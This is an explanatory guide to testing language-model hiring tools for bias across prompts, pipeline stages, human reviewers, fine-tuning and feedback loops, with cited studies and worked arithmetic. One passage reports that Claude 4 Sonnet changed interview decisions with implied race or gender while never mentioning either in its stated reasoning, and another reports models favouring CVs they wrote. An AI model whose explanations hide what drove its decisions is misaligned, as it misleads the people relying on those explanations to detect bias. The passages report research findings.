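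A stricter threshold can also turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in results. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that admits 50% of group A admits 46% of group B, a ratio of 0.92. If it admits 5% of group A, it admits 4.05% of group B, and the ratio falls to 0.81. If it admits 1% of group A, the ratio is 0.76. A provider who compared average scores would report a tiny gap and miss the serious one that arises when an employer interviews only the top 1% of applicants.

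*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found something similar in 18 language models that screened anonymised CVs containing subtle social and cultural clues. Results were further from the researchers' ideal when the models scored each CV and shortlisted the best than when they compared candidates directly. Several models showed only small gaps between groups in the scoring test but were still far from the ideal, which suggests that slight shifts in scores decided who scored highest and was shortlisted.

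### The prompt and its context

A provider usually tests a model with a short, simple prompt. A deployer then adds its name, values, hiring rules and other details it considers useful. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether these additions affect fairness.

They took 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. They then asked each model to decide whether to offer the candidate an interview. In every prompt, they also told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings. The main results are averages over all four.

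Karvonen and Marks found that with a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates were about 2 percentage points or less. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the averaged results was about 12 points, and gaps reached 15 points with some individual wordings.

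The bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases such as "from all backgrounds" on Meta's page were the cause, but deleting them left gaps of about the same size. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The simple test would not have revealed this pattern.

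Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the implied race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning. A deployer who asks for an explanation with each score will therefore get plausible text, but cannot use it to test for bias.

Removing names from CVs may not be enough to prevent bias. In another experiment, the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black university or a mostly White one, and models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. The universities may also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole effect.

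Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal activity. They found the patterns that distinguish race and gender and shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This kept gaps below 2.5 points in every test. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 3.7 points for the worst-affected model. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer who rents a closed model has to ask the provider to do it.

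The experiment still left out much of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions. Its models are also now old, and newer ones may well behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical apart from the name. The callback rate from GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was 2.12 points higher for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

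Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one of their models dates from before 2024. They also gave every model the same short instructions, so their test of newer models is closer to Karvonen and Marks's simple test than to the realistic one. Finding no bias in such a test is encouraging, but employers cannot use that result to predict how a model will respond to their own prompts.

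The answer also depends on what the employer asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. For each version, five models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment.

All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The recommended jobs differed much less, with slightly more management roles for men. The written assessments described women as warmer and less assertive, but largely because the researchers had put such words into the women's CVs. To isolate the effect of gender, they gave 300 CVs identical descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models then estimated a higher salary for the male version when told to act as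 an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when told to act as a senior expert.

Most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to call back women than men. The two studies used different CVs and some different models, so their results are not directly comparable. But an employer could plausibly end up with a system that favours women for interviews and men for pay, and testing only one of those outputs would be misleading.

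### Several stages in a row

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), American enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here is a hypothetical process with two stages, each of which passes the rule.

| | Men | Women | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
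| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass the CV screen | 800 (40%) | 680 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Pass the online test, of those who took it | 400 (50%) | 289 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Pass both, of all applicants | 400 (20%) | 289 (14.45%) | 0.72 |

If two suppliers each sold one of these tools, both could truthfully advertise a ratio above 0.8, and the employer would still fail the rule. With five such stages, the overall ratio would be 0.44.

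*Fair Pipelines* (2017) derives a similar multiplication for gaps in true positive rates, with the extra assumption that the first stage's disparity also holds among the people the second stage should select. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove more generally that components that are each fair alone can form an unfair system. They also prove that a careful designer can sometimes build a fair system from components that seem unfair.

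A later stage can also undo an earlier correction, even if nobody is biased. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used records of 799,000 applicants to eight American technology companies to simulate a policy of shortlisting equal numbers of men and women. In jobs with fewer female than male applicants, women made up 31% of applicants and 50% of the shortlist. After an unbiased manager chose from the shortlist, women made up 41% of those selected. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%.

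This is because a smaller pool has fewer people with very high scores. To fill half the shortlist with women, the algorithm has to accept some with lower scores than the shortlisted men. If the manager looks for the same qualities as the algorithm, he or she will tend to give those women lower marks too. The more closely the two agree, the less the policy achieves. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated a correlation of 0.43 between their assessments. The correlation was higher in finance and engineering, where a CV shows the relevant skills more clearly.

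An auditor who saw the share of women drop from 50% to 41% might therefore blame the managers for bias they did not have. However, the figures come from a simulation. The researchers had to estimate the managers' opinions with a model that predicted their decisions only moderately well, and they assumed that managers would not change their behaviour in response to the policy.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. If one group has less access to that model, or less money to pay for it, its members will be at a disadvantage. A test that only swaps names would miss this, because both versions of each CV would have the same author.

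### People who follow, ignore or override the advice

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a check works. They recruited 528 people online and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were qualified White men, two were equally qualified men who were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. Sometimes they saw advice that the researchers had made up to favour one group. The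 table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Advice shown | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

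Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. People who thought the advice was poor still followed some of it.

Reliance also varied with whom the advice favoured. Among participants who said the advice was not important to them, severely biased advice shifted choices by about 4 points when it matched racial stereotypes about the job and by about 49 points when it contradicted them. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that a deployer should not judge staff's reliance on the system only by asking them about it.

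These participants were not professional recruiters deciding about real people, all the candidates were men, and everyone saw the version without advice first. Experienced staff with more time might do better. But the experiment gives little reason to assume that a deployer's own reviewers will catch biased advice, so the deployer should have to show that they do.

People can also create a disparity by overriding the model's advice. Suppose a model passes 400 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, so any test of the model shows equal selection rates. Recruiters then advance 25% of the rejected applicants in group A, perhaps because they recognise the names of their schools, but only 5% in group B. The final totals are 550 for group A and 430 for group B, a ratio of 0.78.

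Raman and colleagues note that New York City's law on automated hiring tools exempted tools with human oversight, although studies show that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

### Changes after the provider wrote the card

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can improve a model's work and add a bias at the same time. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. Each model had to pick one of two candidates for a vacancy, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest race, sex and age. They ran 121,600 requests per version across 76 occupations.

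After the extra training, the models matched candidates' skills to the job better, but they also called back older applicants 3.6 percentage points less often. The shift appeared in eight of the ten models. For the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the researchers traced it to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The same stage brought the biggest improvement in matching skills.

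The providers did this training themselves, but a deployer that fine-tunes a model on its past hiring decisions uses the same technique, usually with less varied examples. The deployer would notice the better shortlists and could easily miss the effect on older applicants.

Even the company that does the fine-tuning may not know the full origins of the model it started from. Chae and colleagues, who surveyed model cards, note that developers often train one model on text or judgements from another without saying so. They call this problem "hidden heritage" and want cards to name the upstream models, so that anyone building on a model can trace where a behaviour came from.

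Retrieval and agent tools change the system without changing the model. Retrieval adds documents to the prompt, such as profiles of a company's best employees. If most of those employees are men who went to the same few universities, the profiles may lead the model to favour similar applicants. An agent can use other software, including web search, so it may look up an applicant's work online and find the name and photograph that the employer removed from the CV. None of the hiring experiments above tested retrieval or agents, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the results on company descriptions are reason enough to test for them.

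### Decisions that become later data

An employer learns how well someone works only if it hires them, and a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. If either later trains a model on those records, its past decisions determine what the model can learn.

Suppose 60% of people in each of two groups would do a job well. An employer hires one person from each group, then always hires from the group with the higher success rate so far. There is a 24% chance that the person from group A succeeds and the one from group B fails. Group B's success rate is then zero, and group A's can never fall that low, so the employer never hires from group B again. The opposite result is just as likely, so the employer shuts out one group at least 48% of the time, even though the groups are equally good.

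Anyone who later counted the people in the data would find almost nobody from group B. The few labels that exist would suggest that the group performs badly. Reweighting would make things worse by giving that one failure more influence.

SocialTalent's *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* reports that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago saw a language model do something like this in a hiring simulation, building a stereotype from early bad luck. SocialTalent is a trade blog, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the arithmetic does not depend on it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* warns that such loops can also arise in policing and education and do widespread harm without decision-makers knowing.

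An organisation can break the feedback loop by continuing to learn about people it would otherwise reject. For example, an employer could interview a small random sample of low-scoring applicants and record how they do. This requires extra interviews, but it lets the employer estimate how many good candidates the system misses.

### Why the model still needs its own review

Because so much depends on how a deployer uses a model, it may seem pointless for the provider to examine the training data, and Raman and colleagues partly support this view. They argue that nobody yet understands well how a general-purpose model's training affects fairness in later uses, and they do not currently ask providers to disclose their pretraining data. They also doubt that a provider can remove bias for every purpose. For example, a model that refuses to produce racist language may be no use for finding old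 property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes.

One flaw in a widely used model can reach hundreds of products. Older applicants rejected by one biased recruiter can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the other employers share a model or use different models with the same bias. Bone and colleagues found that the share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% before the extra training to 17.3% after it. Much of the increase came from closer agreement among the models about qualifications. However, the share still varied by race, sex and age, from 12.2% to 21.7%, mainly because of age bias.

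Deployers also struggle to find such flaws because most cannot see the training data and many have too few cases. A clinic with ten patients from a small group learns almost nothing from its own results, but a provider serving 40 such clinics could pool 400 patients.

Dwork and Ilvento's result means that a flawed model can sometimes be part of a fair system, as when dermatologists see the patients whom a skin-cancer classifier serves poorly, the arrangement suggested earlier. But a clinic can set this up only if somebody has found the flaw and told the clinic. The argument for reviewing the data is strongest when a model has one narrow purpose and the provider knows who the patients or applicants will be. For a general-purpose model, a review that finds no problems is only a reason to go on to the next test.

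### Mapping the path and finding the gaps in the card

Suppose an employer wants a language model to score CVs from 1 to 10, and recruiters will read only the highest-scoring CVs. Before testing anything, the employer should draw the path from job advert to offer and mark every point where an applicant can drop out or a score can change.

The path will include steps that people don't usually think of as AI. An online form may not work with a screen reader. Software that extracts text from a CV may scramble a two-column layout or drop accented letters from a name. For each step, the employer should write down who controls it, what information it uses and what record it leaves. The map should also include people who give up partway through the form, since no test of the model will cover them.

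The next job is to compare the map with the provider's card and write down what the card leaves out. The result might read:

> The provider tested an earlier version of this model on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, in English and without a system prompt. Nobody has tested the current version on CVs, with our instructions, our scoring scale or our cut-off. The card has no results for applicants over 50 or for CVs translated into English.

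Each sentence gives the employer something to test or a question for the provider.

### Running matched cases from end to end

A matched test runs two versions of the same case through the whole process. The versions differ only in one clue, such as the name. The employer should use its real prompt, documents, tools and cut-off, and compare who reaches the recruiter instead of comparing raw scores.

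Only pairs with different results reveal a gap. If $b$ pairs favour one version, $c$ favour the other and there are $n$ pairs in all, then

$$\text{gap in selection rates} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues found 953 pairs in which only the White-sounding name got a callback and 443 in which only the Black-sounding name did. That gives a gap of (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs, both names got the same answer.

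An employer will have far fewer pairs. If the two cases end differently in 30 of 500 pairs, at least 21 of those 30 must favour the same side for the difference to be statistically significant, a gap of 2.4 points. A smaller test can catch gaps as large as those Karvonen and Marks found, but it cannot rule out small ones. Artificial cases take little time or money to produce, so the employer may as well run thousands through the automated steps.

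Some precautions make the result easier to trust:

- Run some cases twice without changing them. Language models can give different answers to identical requests, and this shows how much of the gap could be noise.
- Check that the model notices the clue. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in 504 of their CVs, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. A finding of no bias means little if the model never picked up the clue.
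- Change one thing at a time. If the female version has both a different name and different adjectives, nobody can say which one mattered.
- Include clues other than names, such as graduation dates, career breaks, universities and memberships.

Matched cases keep qualifications equal, so they cannot show how the system treats real differences between groups' records. For example, if the model lowers scores for career breaks and women have more of them, swapping a name will not reveal the effect. Swaps can also produce implausible profiles. Raman and colleagues therefore advise using real data for the main assessment and artificial cases to diagnose particular problems.

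The recruiters need a test too. The employer can give them practice cases in which some scores are deliberately wrong, with the usual time limit, and see how often they correct the mistakes for each group of candidates. The recruiters should know that this is a test, but not which scores are wrong. If they correct unfairly low scores for strong candidates much more often in one group than in another, the employer has found a problem that no test of the model would reveal.

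### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees or acts on the scores. The employer can then check whether its applicants resemble the test cases, how many in each group would pass the cut-off, and whether the scores match current decisions.

Having experienced recruiters judge a random sample of applicants, without seeing their names or scores, is a better check than whether the system matches present decisions, which may be biased. The sample has to include people the system would reject, or the employer will learn nothing about good candidates the system misses.

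Shadow mode would probably catch a badly placed threshold, since the employer would see far too many people passing or failing. It cannot show how recruiters would react to the scores, because they don't see them, or how applicants would adapt once they learned what the system rewards. To test for these effects, the employer needs a small live trial in which applicants can have a person reconsider their case.

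### Setting stopping rules in advance

People find it hard to stop a project once it has a launch date. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* and found that teams often put deadlines, model performance and missing features ahead of fairness. Before the live trial, the employer should therefore write down which results would make it stop the project, and authorize someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch to stop it.

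A stopping rule needs a measure, a limit, a minimum number of cases and a date for the check. The minimum matters because small samples produce false alarms. Suppose the true pass rate is 30% in each of two groups. With 200 applicants in each group, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about one time in seven. With 1,000 in each, this happens about one time in 1,000. Under the American guidelines, agencies may consider evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

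An employer could handle this by setting two limits. If the ratio was below 0.8 in the first 200 cases, the employer would pause the trial while recruiters read all the rejected applications. If the ratio was below 0.8 after 1,000 cases, the employer would end the trial unless it could show a good reason for the difference. A group too small to reach either number of cases needs another safeguard, such as having a person read every application from its members, or every rejected application if the employer does not know who they are.

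There should also be a rule to stop using the system if it does not find better candidates or save a worthwhile amount of time, because even a small risk of unfairness is not worth taking without such a benefit. The old process has to remain available throughout, with enough staff to run it, or stopping will not be possible in practice.

### Measuring final decisions and repeating the test

Once the system is live, the employer should judge its fairness by what happens to applicants. That means recording the model's score, the recruiter's decision and the final result for every applicant, then comparing groups at each stage and over the whole process. If groups receive similar scores but recruiters' decisions differ widely between them, changing the model is the wrong way to close the gap.

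Complaints are a poor substitute for this record. Raman and colleagues point out that people may not realise that a system has harmed them, and that they tend to report striking incidents but not small, constant disadvantages. A rejected applicant seldom knows their own score, let alone the score someone with a different name would have got. Raman and colleagues recommend combining tests run before and after launch, on real and artificial data, and by insiders and outsiders, because each kind finds different problems.

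Any later change can make the results out of date. In Gao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models first favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, then favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and then showed no clear gap. An employer that accepted each update automatically would have reversed its bias without changing any settings.

The employer can keep a fixed set of matched cases and run it after every change to the model, prompt, documents, tools or cut-off. It should add new cases periodically, so that nobody tunes the system to the old ones. It should also run the system in shadow mode again when it adds a new country, kind of job or group of applicants.

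### What providers and deployers must tell each other

Neither organisation can do all of this alone. The table divides the work for a model that one company builds and another uses.

| Step | Provider | Deployer | Information that must pass between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the decision path | Describes its filters, default settings and any models it built on | Draws the full path, including staff and other software | Technical description, and the planned use |
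| Find gaps in the card | Gives results by group, with numbers of cases and test conditions | Compares them with its own applicants | List of untested groups and uses |
| Run matched cases | Offers a test environment and repairs faults inside the model | Supplies realistic cases, prompts and cut-offs | Failed cases, without personal details |
| Run in shadow mode | Gives access to scores and logs | Runs the trial and arranges the blind review | Differences from the provider's own tests |
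| Set stopping rules | States known failures and conditions in which nobody should use the model | Sets limits and names the person who can stop | Contact for urgent faults |
| Measure final decisions | Pools results from many deployers | Records decisions and outcomes by group | Totals by group |
| Repeat after changes | Announces updates before they happen | Reruns the tests, and reports its own changes | Exact version and date of each change |

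A company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result has both sets of duties. Raman and colleagues similarly say that an organisation's responsibility should depend on how much control it actually has.

They also want providers to disclose which organisations use their models and for what. Without that information, an outsider who finds a biased product cannot tell whether the model or what the deployer did to it caused the bias, and each company can blame the other. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, and group labels can put people at risk, so they suggest sharing some details only with regulators or auditors. Totals by group would be enough for most of the exchanges in the table.

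The full procedure would be a heavy burden for a firm that hires three people a year. Such a firm could never collect 1,000 cases and would do better to have a person read every application. Alternatively, a large supplier could run the matched tests for several small customers and share the results, provided they all use the same prompt and cut-off.

The most important contract term is advance notice of model changes. If a provider can replace the model without warning, a deployer cannot know which version its test results apply to. The deployer should then ask for a fixed version and enough time to test the next one before switching, or find a supplier that offers both.
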